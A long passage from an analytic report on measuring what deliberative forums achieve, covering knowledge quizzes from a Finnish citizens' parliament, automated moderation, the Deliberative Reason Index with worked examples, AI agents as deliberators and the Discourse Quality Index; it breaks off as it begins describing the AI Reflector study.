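Most questions on these tests measure only recall, but recall still matters because people can't use facts they don't remember. Many participants also fail these tests even though the answers are in their briefing packs, so a correct answer is at least a sign that they paid attention. It doesn't show that they can apply what they know.

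Organisers could test understanding as well as memory at little extra cost. Asking people to name the three charges in the Finnish fuel duty (one on energy content, one on carbon dioxide and a fee for emergency supplies) tests memory. To test whether people understand what the carbon charge does, organisers could ask whether cutting only that charge would lower the price more for a fuel that emits a lot of carbon dioxide or for one that emits little. A participant could get the second question right without remembering all three charges, and would arguably be better prepared to discuss the tax than someone who could only name them.

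A simpler check is to include questions that the briefing pack doesn't answer. Grönlund and colleagues did this with two of their eight.

### What the Finns learned

| Question | Right before | Right after | Answer in the pack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people inject drugs | 11% | 54% | Yes |
| Most used drug in Finland | 62% | 81% | Yes |
| Which claim about medical cannabis is true | 31% | 85% | Yes |
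| What substitution treatment is | 29% | 40% | No |
| What makes up the fuel excise duty | 12% | 33% | Yes |
| What the tax subsidy for diesel is | 19% | 43% | Yes |
| Largest source of road traffic emissions | 69% | 84% | Yes |
| What the "burden-sharing sector" is | 10% | 25% | No |

On average, participants got 30 per cent of the answers right before the event and 56 per cent afterwards. (The Finnish text says that more than 55 per cent answered *every* question correctly, which can't be right, because only 25 per cent could say what the burden-sharing sector is. The Swedish summary in the same report describes the figure correctly.)

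Scores rose by an average of 29 points on the six questions that the pack answered and by 13 points on the other two. Taken at face value, the 13-point rise is more interesting, because participants must have learned those answers somewhere else. The experts are a likely source, because the two questions used terms that a specialist might explain in passing. Substitution treatment means treating opioid dependence with replacement medication, and the burden-sharing sector is the part of the economy outside emissions trading, such as transport and farming. Other participants may have explained the terms too, but it isn't possible to tell from the scores who did.

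Guessing could also account for the whole of that rise. Random guessing on four options would get about 25 per cent right, yet scores on half of the questions were below that before the weekend, so many people must have skipped them or chosen a tempting wrong answer. In the worst case, nobody learned anything, everyone who was right the first time was right again, and everyone else guessed at random. The score for the burden-sharing sector would then rise from 10 to about 33 per cent, and the score for substitution treatment from 29 to 47 per cent. Both rises are larger than the actual ones. The fuel duty score would also rise by more than it did, but only narrowly.

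The worst case is unlikely, and even if it happened, guessing would explain only part of the other five gains. For medical cannabis, guessing would have raised the score from 31 to 48 per cent, but it rose to 85. People clearly learned things that were in the pack, but the evidence that they learned anything beyond it is much weaker.

Grönlund and colleagues report no control group, so their figures include anything participants would have learned anyway. A 24-point gain in knowledge of the diesel subsidy would be unusual over an autumn without the study, but participants who got a question wrong in the first survey had a reason to look for the answer, and they could consult the pack throughout. Those who took part online may have had it within reach when they filled in the last survey.

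Participants strongly rejected the statement that they had learned nothing new about the topics, giving it an average of 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the test showed that they had learned something. But two-thirds of them still couldn't say what the fuel duty consists of after a weekend spent partly on discussing fuel taxes, a gap that the rating doesn't reflect.

The organisers go a step further and suggest that the participants' changes of opinion were based on knowledge, because average knowledge rose too. Support for legalising cannabis had gone up from 4.1 to 5.3 out of 10, and support for abolishing a tax on diesel vehicles had fallen from 6.1 to 4.9. Two averages can move together without one causing the other, though. It would be more convincing if the people who learned most about diesel taxes were also the ones who changed their minds about them. (Whether their opinions also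 became more consistent is a separate question.)

### A moderator without a persona

The 671 Finns were assigned by lottery to one of three formats. Two hundred met in a Helsinki hotel with human moderators, 234 met by video with human moderators, and 237 used the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which manages the speaking queue automatically.

Gelauff and colleagues designed the platform without a moderator persona, so no named character talks to the group, sums up or reacts. A participant with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the platform nudges everyone. It reminds the group when the time for an agenda item is nearly up, and moves on automatically at 120 per cent of that time if the members haven't already voted to.

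The platform deliberately leaves false statements uncorrected. If someone says that lorries cause most road emissions in Finland, the software doesn't intervene, so any correction has to come from the group. Stanford's guidelines also bar human moderators from correcting false statements or adding outside information.

Participants therefore have to get facts in other ways. The screen shows arguments for and against each proposal, which the organisers have vetted in advance. Software tracks which arguments the group has discussed least, and sometimes nudges a quiet participant by quoting one of these and asking for their opinion. The group can also spend its last 15 minutes writing questions for experts. Each member proposes a question, and the group ranks and edits them, then votes for two to submit.

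In Alsobay and colleagues' terms, this is nearly all process rather than content. The AI only transcribes speech, estimates whether a contribution is relevant or abusive, and keeps track of the arguments. Human supervisors decide what to do about abuse.

The software randomly skips some nudges so that the developers can estimate how well they work. This feature could also help in studying learning. If a later quiz asked about the arguments that the nudges quote, researchers could compare people who got a particular nudge with people for whom the software skipped it. This would be a clean test of whether the nudges teach people anything, and it would need no extra participants.

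### Four statements about the climate

The platform's best-known trial is America in One Room: Climate and Energy, held in 2021. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues compared 962 people who deliberated on the platform with a control group of 661 who only answered the surveys. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, drew both samples from the same national panel and weighted them to be comparable. Both groups answered the surveys in early August and again in late September.

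Participants agreed more strongly with four statements about climate change after deliberating, while the control group's agreement did not change. The increase was largest among people who had been most opposed to climate policies. The researchers treat the increase as a sign that participants' beliefs had become more accurate.

Whether the score measures knowledge depends on the statements and on how people answered. The article calls them "factual statements" in one place, but elsewhere says the score measures "one's level of belief about climate change being a problem". Whether something is a problem depends partly on facts and partly on values, so a person who knows exactly how much the planet has warmed but cares little about it would score low.

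Another difficulty is that people rated their agreement from 0 to 10, and more agreement always counted as better. Somebody who moves from 2 to 7 on a well-established fact has probably become better informed, but somebody who moves from 8 to 10 may only have become more certain. On a quiz about emissions, by contrast, people can guess too high or too low, so a general increase in concern wouldn't improve their scores.

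The same participants also became more worried about the environment, and nearly all the changes in their policy views were towards doing more about climate change. Their stronger agreement with the four true statements could be part of this general shift rather than its cause. Adding a few statements that exaggerate the danger would have helped to distinguish learning from greater alarm. Participants who had learned something would have come to agree more with the true statements and less with the exaggerated ones, while those who had mostly become more alarmed would have agreed more with both.

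The researchers also say that participation raised scores on a separate climate knowledge scale. This evidence is more relevant, but they use the scale mainly as one step in a statistical model of how deliberation affects voting, so it's hard to tell from the article what participants learned or how much.

In any case, a comparison with people who only answered surveys can't show what the automated moderation contributed.

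### When a human and a machine do equally well

The three formats in the Finnish trial differed only in the moderator, so the trial can compare moderators. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, predicted that participants would learn about the issues equally in all three formats. Herne and Grönlund, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, report that participants learned in all three. The degree of change differed slightly, but overall the format did not affect the outcomes.

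The organisers told the human moderators to step in only when the discussion stalled, when someone dominated or stayed silent, or when someone was disrespectful. All participants had the same information pack and the same experts, and the largest gains came on questions that the pack answered. A moderator who supplies no facts, whether human or automated, can affect scores on a factual quiz only indirectly, so an effect would have been surprising.

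Because the gains were equal, an organiser who planned to hire moderators can probably use this software instead without participants learning much less. The trial doesn't show that the software adds to learning, since every group had some kind of moderation.

A trial of this size can rule out only that people learned much less in one format than in the other. With 237 people in one format and 234 in the other, a true difference of about 0.26 standard deviations would have had an 80 per cent chance of showing up as significant. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 20 points (a guess), that is about 5 points, or a fifth of the average gain. The difference would actually need to be larger to have that chance, because people in the same small group learn from each other, so their scores are not independent. Nesta, a British innovation charity, compared online and in-person workshops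 and found similar shifts in attitude, with no significant difference, but pointed out that this doesn't prove the two formats identical.

The Finnish exit survey favoured meeting in the hotel, although the quiz results gave little reason to prefer it. In the hotel, 95 per cent of participants were very or fairly satisfied, compared with 93 per cent online with a human moderator and 83 per cent on the automated platform. The share who were *very* satisfied was 70 per cent in the hotel, 46 per cent with the online human moderator and 39 per cent on the automated platform. People who met in person also reported a larger improvement in their understanding of other people's perspectives.

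Meeting in the hotel might still be the right choice, since people may have gained something there that a quiz on fuel duty doesn't measure. But Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, quotes Kaisa Herne, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the automated format is considerably less expensive. If a fixed budget pays for twice as many participants and each learns about as much, total learning roughly doubles, even if the software doesn't improve anyone's discussion.

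A 2025 trial in Nepal extended the comparison to a place with less reliable technology. Participants discussed agricultural policy over an audio-only version of the platform. Gelauff and colleagues say that the Finnish findings mostly held there, but they are referring to shifts in opinion. The trial is therefore evidence that the software works in difficult conditions, but it doesn't show whether participants' knowledge changed.

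### Software that does more than keep time

Tools that intervene in the argument itself are a better test of whether AI can add to learning. The idea predates language models. In a randomised field experiment published in 2017, researchers added an "artificial facilitator" to an online forum where people posted arguments for and against a political initiative and rated each other's. The program followed fixed rules. If someone rated an argument poorly and neither answered it nor supported an existing reply, the program asked them to explain why they disagreed. If a strong counterargument appeared, it could ask people whether they wanted to revise their opinion.

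The facilitator made participants interact more, as the researchers had expected from the argumentative theory of reasoning that Mercier and Landemore defend. It only partially increased their knowledge, and whether a participant learned more depended partly on psychological differences. By chance, the group with the facilitator contained more people who strongly supported the initiative, but the researchers found the same results after adjusting for this.

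People answered each other more but did not reliably learn more facts. A plausible reason is that someone who has to defend a claim may check it or may just restate it more forcefully, and only checking will improve their quiz score. A current language model could supply the missing fact, which the 2017 program couldn't. This might raise scores considerably, but so does a good briefing pack, so a study of the model would have to include one for comparison.

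*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment in Finland in spring 2026 in which about 400 university students deliberated on the use of AI in higher education. Some students used AI to learn about the topic and others didn't. Separately, AI helped to integrate the participants' viewpoints in some groups but not in others. With all four combinations, the researchers can estimate the effect of each use and check whether one changes the effect of the other. They surveyed the students before and after deliberation, and planned to analyse knowledge gains alongside attitudes and trust.

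The abstract mentions this analysis but gives no results. The design compares people who learn about an issue with AI to people who learn about it without AI, so it should answer a question that the Citizens' Parliament could not. If the students who used AI score higher, the questions will need checking, because someone who has had a topic explained by an AI system for half an hour has an obvious advantage on a quiz about that explanation.

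## Consistency between reasons and opinions

Someone can answer every question about fuel taxes correctly and still want two things that seem to conflict, such as deep cuts in emissions and a larger tax subsidy for diesel.

Tests of consistency check for mismatches among people's reasons and opinions. They suit political questions because nobody has to decide which opinion is right. However, researchers use "consistency" to mean different things. It can mean that a person's opinions on related questions go together, that people's rankings fit an ordering of the options along a single line, or that how much people agree on reasons matches how much they agree on policies.

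### Opinions that go together

Attitude constraint is how much knowing one of a person's opinions helps to predict the others. The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea in 1964. Researchers usually measure constraint by correlating people's answers to related questions.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 people want more spending on railways, and 50 oppose building new roads. If 25 people hold both views, the two opinions are unrelated and the correlation is 0. If 40 people hold both views after a weekend of deliberation, the correlation rises to 0.6. An ordinary poll would show no change, because 50 people still hold each view.

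Participants' opinions might have become more constrained because they learned that roads and railways compete for the same budget. But someone who takes every opinion from a party leaflet also has highly constrained opinions. Learning can also reduce constraint. For example, a person who used to see railways as good and roads as bad might discover that a growing town needs both.

In *A Different Take on the Deliberative Poll* (2005), Sturgis, Roberts and Allum examined whether constraint, the degree to which a person's opinions fit together, rose in British deliberative polls. It rose on some issues but not consistently. Participants in deliberative polls usually learn facts, so this mixed result suggests that knowing more doesn't automatically make people's opinions more consistent.

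### Preferences along one line

Suppose a council can build a whole tram line, half of one, or none. A third of residents rank the options, from best to worst, as whole, half, none. Another third rank them half, none, whole, and the rest rank them none, whole, half. Two-thirds then prefer the whole line to half, two-thirds prefer half to none, and two-thirds prefer none to the whole line. Whichever option the council chooses, a majority prefers another one.

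This can't happen if preferences are single-peaked (leaving aside ties). Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be put in one order, here from the whole line to none, so that everybody has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Residents can still disagree completely about what to build, as long as they agree, in effect, that the question is how much tram line to have.

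A common measure is the largest share of the group whose rankings fit the same line. With three options, the one that the fewest people rank last goes in the middle, and everyone who doesn't rank it last fits. If half a line is the middle option, and 30 out of 100 residents rank it last before deliberating and 15 do so afterwards, the score rises from 70 to 85 per cent. The score can't fall below two-thirds, because the three options can't each be last for more than a third of the group.

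List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean applied this idea to deliberative polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). Participants' rankings came closer to fitting a single line after deliberation. The change was larger on less prominent issues, and among people who knew more at the end and so seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement did not generally increase, so the change was not merely a by-product of it.

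This is fairly good evidence that deliberation can organise opinions as well as change them. The link with knowledge is harder to interpret, because attentive people would probably both learn more facts and notice what the options have in common. Someone whose ranking doesn't fit the line isn't necessarily confused, either. They might want the whole tram route or none because half a route would cost a lot and go nowhere useful.

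### From ratings to an index

Constraint and single-peakedness can both improve without anyone giving reasons for their opinions. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) covers reasons as well as policies. It grew out of Niemeyer and Dryzek's *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007), which proposed alternatives to consensus as the goal of deliberation, including "inter-subjective rationality". *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) explains that in a group with this property, people who agree on policies also agree on the reasons for them, and people who disagree on policies also disagree on the reasons.

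Niemeyer and Veri, in *Deliberative Reason Index*, a 2022 book chapter, set out the calculation:

1. Each participant rates statements about the issue, usually 20 to 40 of them, from "disagree" to "agree". The statements cover values and beliefs as well as facts, and researchers call them considerations.
2. Each participant ranks a set of policies, usually between five and ten.
3. For every pair of participants, the researcher correlates their ratings of the statements and then, separately, their rankings of the policies. Both are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of people's answers. They run from 1 (the same order) to −1 (exactly the reverse).
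4. The researcher plots each pair as a point, with agreement on reasons along one axis and agreement on policies along the other. A pair whose two correlations are equal lies on the diagonal. The distance of any other pair from the diagonal is *d* = |policy correlation − reason correlation| / √2.
5. The researcher averages these distances for each participant and converts the result into a score, DRI = (λ − 2 × average distance) / λ. The group's DRI is the average of its members' scores.

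The symbol λ stands for the largest average distance a group can have, which Niemeyer and Veri put at √2 / 2 for large groups. With that value, the square roots cancel and the formula becomes

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations.

*The Deliberative Deficit* uses this shorter version. A group scores 1 if every pair's correlations match and 0 if the average gap is 0.5.

### Three people and a high street

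Ana, Ben and Chloe are discussing cars on their town's high street. They rate only five statements, which keeps the arithmetic short, and each person uses every rating once.

| Statement (5 = agree most) | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The air on the street is unhealthy | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Shops depend on customers who drive | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Older people need to park nearby | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Children should be able to walk there safely | 4 | 5 | 2 |
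| The council wastes money on road schemes | 1 | 1 | 3 |

They also rank four policies. Only Ben changes his ranking after the discussion.

| Policy (1 = first choice) | Ana | Ben before | Ben after | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Close it at weekends | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lower the speed limit | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Leave it as it is | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With five statements and no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus the sum of the squared differences divided by 20. With four policies, the divisor is 10. Ana's and Ben's ratings differ by one point on two statements, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Their policy rankings before the discussion differ by two places on two policies, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the correlation is 0.2. The gap between the two correlations is 0.7.

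| Pair | Reasons | Policies before | Gap before | Policies after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Chloe | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Chloe | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The average gap falls from 0.47 to 0.20, so the DRI rises from 0.07 to 0.60. The score rises because Ben, who shares nearly all of Ana's concerns, now prefers policies similar to hers. Nobody has changed their mind about the reasons, Chloe still wants the opposite of what Ana wants, and Ben has moved further from Chloe.

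These figures use the value of λ for large groups. Niemeyer and Veri put λ at 0.47 for a group of three. With that value, the same answers would give a rise from −0.40 to 0.40.

### What happened in 19 forums

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, calculated the index for 19 forums in Western countries. Seventeen were mini-publics and two brought together stakeholders, people with a particular interest in the issue. The index rose in 16 of the 19. (An earlier working paper, *Intersubjective reasoning in political deliberation* (2019), had found that consistency improved in 13 of 14 mini-public studies.)

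The median change was 0.13, and individual changes ranged from −0.13 to 0.56. Eleven of the increases were significant at the 5 per cent level in one-sided tests. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between forums, deliberating raised the score by an estimated average of 0.113, from about 0.32. By the published formula, the average gap between agreement on reasons and agreement on policies therefore shrank by about a sixth, from 0.34 to 0.28.

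The index rose most in a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who considered what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Before deliberating, they largely agreed that the forest and the nearby reef needed protection, but disagreed about the road. Niemeyer and Veri blame this disagreement on campaigners on both sides, whose misleading or symbolic arguments had drawn attention away from what people agreed on. The jurors' opinions about the considerations then changed little, but their policy rankings changed a lot. Most ended up wanting to close the road, and the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

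Only two of the studies had a control group. In the Australian study of genome editing, the control group's score rose by 0.02 and the deliberating group's by 0.13. In Uppsala, Sweden, the control group's score fell by 0.12, while the two deliberating groups' scores rose by 0.19 and 0.24. Both comparisons favour deliberation. But the fall in Uppsala wasn't statistically significant, so the score of a group of 20 people can apparently change by 0.12 by chance. A rise of about 0.1 in one small forum is therefore very weak evidence.

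Missing answers are another weakness. The analysis includes 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, and only 52 of the 152 in the Australian Citizens' Parliament, where the index fell by 0.13. People who complete a long survey twice may well have taken the deliberation most seriously.

Later figures are similar. *The Deliberative Deficit* gives an average rise of 0.099 for 407 people in 12 citizens' assemblies, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.026 to 0.196. The 12 include some of the same forums as the earlier figures, such as one about a bridge in Fremantle, so this isn't independent confirmation. But it suggests that a rise of 0.1 is a reasonable expectation for an assembly led by people.

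### Getting to know the group first

Niemeyer and colleagues found that the index was most strongly related to group building, by which they mean activities at the start that prepare people to deliberate together. They distinguish five levels. Averaging their published results for each level gives a clear pattern:

| Level | What happens at the start | Forums | Average change in DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
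| 1 | Little or nothing | 1 | −0.13 |
| 2 | Formal introductions | 3 | +0.04 |
| 3 | A briefing on how to deliberate | 4 | +0.13 |
| 4 | Participants work out their own rules | 10 | +0.20 |
| 5 | Their own rules, plus training such as mindfulness | 1 | +0.24 |

They suggest that participants who write their own rules feel the rules are theirs, and that people who trust each other take unfamiliar views more seriously. This is plausible, but the forums also differed in topic, length and purpose. Niemeyer and Veri mention evidence that voting on ready-made options may lower the index compared with letting participants develop their own, so some of the pattern could come from how the forums ended.

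The Uppsala study offers a better comparison because its two deliberating groups had the same topic and survey. One had a briefing (level 3) and the other had level 5 group building. Their gains differed by only 0.05, less than half the change in the control group. Settling the question would require many more groups, with the type of group building assigned at random.

Niemeyer and colleagues rated each issue's complexity from 1 to 4, based on how many options it involved, how technical it was and how large an area it covered. Complexity had no clear effect by itself, but they found that it lowered the index mainly where group building was weak. Their published coefficients imply that, in a forum advising decision-makers directly, each extra point of complexity goes with a score about 0.18 lower when group building is at level 2, 0.06 lower at level 4, and no lower at level 5. These figures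 are rough because the model estimates six forum-level effects from only 16 forums.

Age, gender, education and the number of days a forum lasted made no reliable difference, although the researchers had expected longer forums to do better. The two stakeholder forums gained less than the citizens' forums on the same topics (0.08 against 0.13 for forest management, and −0.07 against 0.29 for biobanks). Niemeyer and colleagues describe this comparison as very provisional.

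### Can conformity raise the score?

Niemeyer and colleagues say that conformity should *lower* the index, because people who give in to the group would move closer on policies without moving closer on reasons. That is true of Chloe. If she and Ben both adopted Ana's policy ranking and all three kept their own reasons, the DRI would fall to −1.27. (Very small groups can score below −1 on the large-group formula.)

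Ben already shared Ana's reasons, so copying her policies would raise his DRI as much as working out what his own concerns imply. Published data suggest that Ben's position is common. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, many groups start out agreeing more on reasons than on policies. In those groups, anything that brings policy rankings closer together raises the DRI at first. Suppose every pair in a group has a correlation of 0.6 on reasons and 0.1 on policies, which gives a DRI of 0. If everybody copies one person's policy ranking, the policy correlations all become 1, the gap between the two correlations shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, and the DRI rises to 0.2.

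The Bloomfield Track jury closely fits this description. Its members agreed on the reasons beforehand, and their policy rankings then converged. Niemeyer and Veri's explanation is that the jurors stopped being distracted by misleading claims. That may be right, but the index would have risen in much the same way if a few persuasive jurors had talked the others into closing the road.

Niemeyer and colleagues concede that the index would also rise if people conformed on both reasons and policies. One of their two replies is that participants answer the surveys in private, so they gain nothing socially by conforming. This deals with people who pretend to agree, but not with people who sincerely assume that the majority must be right.

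Their other reply is better, because conformity wouldn't explain why pairs in the Uppsala study who still disagreed about both reasons and policies also moved closer to the diagonal. Researchers could test the conformity explanation in every forum by recalculating the index with only the pairs who still disagree about policy at the end. The data are public, so this would need no new participants.

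Scores can also change because people leave. In one climate forum, the most committed sceptics walked out after realising that their views would not prevail, and Niemeyer and colleagues write that deliberative reason improved once the sceptics had gone. An organiser who compared everyone present at the start with everyone present at the end could mistake the effect of the walkout for an improvement in participants' reasoning.

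### The choice of statements

Leaving one statement out of a short survey can change the result a lot. If the high street survey had not mentioned air quality, the score for the same three people would have risen from −0.07 to 0.20 instead of from 0.07 to 0.60. A survey with 30 statements is less sensitive to any one of them, but someone still has to decide which statements to include.

Niemeyer and Veri acknowledge that very general survey statements can produce a high score before anyone has deliberated, because it is easy to be consistent about them. Including irrelevant statements or omitting an important one can make the score artificially low. Niemeyer and Veri recommend several rounds of pilot testing and warn against directly comparing scores from different surveys.

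Using the same survey before and after removes only some of the problem. Suppose participants learn that fire engines use the high street to reach the hospital, and several change their policy rankings as a result. If no survey statement mentions emergency access, the survey will record the change in their rankings but not the reason for it. The index could then fall even though they responded sensibly to new information. Flechtner warns more generally that missing considerations can cause changes in agreement that researchers can't explain.

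Flechtner's thesis proposes using AI to write the survey. Researchers normally have to compile the statements from long interviews and media coverage. His method, developed for a Swiss citizens' assembly on healthcare costs, sorts a large collection of news articles by topic and has a language model draft statements from the most relevant ones, which people then assess. This could greatly reduce the work needed to use the index. However, using the same model to brief the participants and write the statements would be unwise, because the survey might then cover only the considerations that the briefing emphasised.

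### What chance alone would produce

Niemeyer and Veri describe a DRI of 0 as a complete absence of consistency, but people who answer at random can score well above 0. The correlation between two long random rankings is usually close to 0, so two random respondents tend to have correlations near 0 on both the statements and the policies. The DRI is higher when these two correlations are closer to each other. If respondents rank 30 statements at random, the expected score is about 0.1 with five policies, just under 0.3 with seven and just under 0.4 with ten.

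So a typical score of 0.32 before deliberation may be far better than chance in one survey and no better than chance in another. This is less of a problem when measuring how much a score changes, because the survey has the same number of statements and policies before and after deliberation.

A permutation test gives a more suitable baseline. *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, includes one that tests whether the links between considerations and policies are likely to be due to chance. The general method is to shuffle the data so that one person's reasons are paired with another person's policies, recalculate the score, and repeat thousands of times. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, people's reasons are probably related to their policies.

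For example, the final policy rankings of the three people on the high street can be distributed among them in six ways. The real arrangement scores 0.60, and so does the one that swaps Ana's ranking with Ben's. The other four score below −1. A random arrangement would therefore score as well as the real one a third of the time, and three people are too few to rule out chance.

The test also helps identify a group that scores a perfect 1 because its members agree about everything. Shuffling their answers would leave the score at 1, so the test would find no evidence of a link between reasons and opinions. Researchers still need the earlier survey and a control group to show that deliberation caused a link, because a permutation test on the final survey can't show this.

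The package includes both the original DRI formula and an adjusted one, which it uses by default. Any study that reports a DRI should specify which formula it used.

### Consistent and wrong

Suppose everyone in the town wrongly believes that closing the high street would bankrupt the shops. Residents who care most about the shops oppose closing it, and those who care most about clean air accept the bankruptcies and support it. The group could score 1 because its members understand each other's positions perfectly, even though they are all wrong about the shops.

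This follows from Niemeyer and colleagues' deliberate choice of a measure that involves no outside judgement about what a group should conclude. They chose it partly because such judgements are so hard to make in politics. They also argue that good deliberation should eliminate views that are coherent but indefensible, such as conspiracy theories, because participants have to take account of every relevant consideration. Deliberation may do this, but the index can't confirm it, because a consideration that nobody in the group knows about doesn't affect how well their answers match.

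There is some evidence that people with false beliefs are less consistent too. In a survey before a climate deliberation, 43 self-described sceptics had a DRI of 0.39 and 59 non-sceptics had a DRI of 0.59. Niemeyer and Veri interpret the difference as poorer reasoning among the sceptics. It might also mean that people reject climate science for a wider variety of reasons than they accept it, or that the survey's statements described the non-sceptics' thinking better.

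Because each person's score depends on how well their answers match the rest of the group's, someone who notices a connection that everyone else has missed could get the lowest score. A factual quiz would help to identify both that person and the townspeople who are wrong about the shops, and would add only a few minutes to the survey.

### Groups made up of AI systems

No published study appears to have scored people who used an AI-mediated deliberation tool on attitude constraint, single-peakedness or the DRI. The closest work uses language models as the participants. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents answered DRI surveys from 12 citizens' assemblies. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents also discussed the topic for two rounds between the surveys. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

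When the instructions explained what good deliberation involves, discussion raised the index by about 0.029 in the AI groups (confidence interval −0.004 to 0.076), compared with 0.099 for people. The effect varied by topic. It was largest for the Fremantle bridge, at about 0.24, and negative for Swiss healthcare reform and Uppsala's policy on begging.

The AI agents had little disagreement to resolve, since the average distance between their survey answers was 6.5 at the start, compared with 18.8 for people. In a smaller trial of 60 deliberations, the agents played characters modelled on real participants' values, which raised the distance to 27.7, but the index still didn't improve. Discussion brought the agents closer on reasons but not on policies. People discussing the same topics had moved closer on both, and slightly more on policies.

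These results don't show what happens when people use AI. A tool that only manages the speaking queue could help a human group become more consistent even if its model would be a poor participant. The results matter more for tools like Fulay and Roy's, in which a language model speaks for absent stakeholders. *The Deliberative Deficit* also summarises a comparison of 54 language models with 526 people. The models' answers fitted the human pattern of reasons and policies less well than people's own answers did (0.18 against 0.34). A model may therefore name an absent group's concerns correctly and still misjudge which policies the group would favour.

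Testing a real tool would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign groups to deliberate with or without it and give everyone a DRI survey before and after. They should report changes in agreement on reasons and on policies separately, as well as the combined score. The separate results would be particularly informative for the Habermas Machine. If its users converge on policies while their reasons stay as far apart as before, they have probably accepted a compromise without reaching a shared understanding of the issue.

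The findings on group building suggest a second comparison. Online tools often save time by going straight to the topic, and the Habermas Machine's users never spoke to each other. If group building matters as much as Niemeyer and colleagues think, giving participants half an hour to agree on their own rules might improve consistency more than using a better language model.

Much of the data needed to measure attitude constraint probably exists already. Hewitt and colleagues had people rate several related proposals before and after talking to a chatbot, and the original deliberative polls had asked about the same proposals. Correlating the answers within each topic would show whether people's opinions became more tightly connected after ten minutes with a chatbot, and whether they also did after a weekend with other people.

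## The quality of arguments in the discussion

Quiz results, opinion ratings and consistency scores come from surveys, so researchers can calculate them without reading the discussion. A transcript shows whether people gave reasons, answered each other and took objections seriously, though not what they learned or believed afterwards. Many AI tools are meant to improve the discussion itself, so the transcript is an obvious place to look for an effect.

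### Scoring two messages

In *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues built the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) with parliaments in mind. They based it on the ideas of Jürgen Habermas, who held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects accepts its consequences after a free exchange of reasons. A coder scores only the parts of a speech that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't happen. Li and colleagues adapted the index to online chat and replaced one of its seven scores, on whether anyone interrupted the speaker, with a score for engaging with what others have said.

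In a hypothetical online discussion about opening a town library on Sundays, Priya objects that staff cost more at weekends. One person then writes, "We should definitely open the library on Sundays." Another writes, "Priya is right that weekend staff cost more. But people who work all week can't come on other days, so Sunday opening would let them use a library they already pay for. Could we open on Sundays and close on Monday mornings instead?"

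| What the coder scores | Range | Bare assertion | Reasoned reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with other people's points | 0–1 | 0 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | 0 | 2 |
| Content of justification (whose good it appeals to) | 0–2 | 1 | 0 |
| Respect for the groups affected | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for other people's proposals | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | 0 | 3 |
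| Constructive politics (seeking agreement) | 0–2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | 10 |

The reply gets 2 for justification because it explains how Sunday opening would help. It would have got 3 with a second complete reason, and only 1 if its reason had no clear link to the proposal. It gets full marks for counterarguments because it accepts that Priya has a point, and for constructive politics because it suggests a compromise. The bare assertion still gets three points, mostly because it contains no insults.

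The third row is odd because the reply loses a point for mentioning people who work all week. Coders give 0 to a message that mentions the interests of a particular group, 1 to a neutral message and 2 to an appeal to the common good.

Two of the index's designers tested it on a 1998 House of Commons debate about women. They agreed on 91.5 per cent of their 504 judgements, but on only 73 per cent of those about the level of justification. All 56 speeches scored zero for constructive politics. Adding the scores together assumes that they tend to rise and fall together, and the evidence for this was mixed. In the nine speeches where the coders could compare five of the components, respect for other people's demands moved in the opposite direction to the other four. Nine speeches is a very small sample, but a total can hide changes in its components that cancel out.

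### False claims can score well

Suppose the library pays its staff the same rate every day. Priya's objection is then false, but the reply that accepts it still scores 10. Someone who wrote "That's wrong, the contract has no weekend rate" would have helped the group most, but might get only 1 out of 3 for respecting counterarguments, because a single negative remark about a counterargument counts as degrading it unless the speaker also says something positive.

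Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't cover the substance of arguments. Habermas considered sincerity essential, but they left it out because coders can't observe whether people mean what they say. They suggest that coders keep notes on things like humour and tone of voice, which the index doesn't score either.

The index doesn't measure whether reasons are true, which matters more when AI is involved because a language model can supply a fluent reason that is well linked to its conclusion but false. If participants repeat it politely, the discussion's score will rise. It would be sensible for any study that uses the index to also fact-check a random sample of messages.

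### Seven minutes before the discussion

Li and his co-authors used their version of the index to test the AI Reflector, the chatbot that questions people before they meet. They gave each participant a short, neutral briefing on one of three US policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters; requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to work, study or volunteer; and letting local police use live facial recognition in public.

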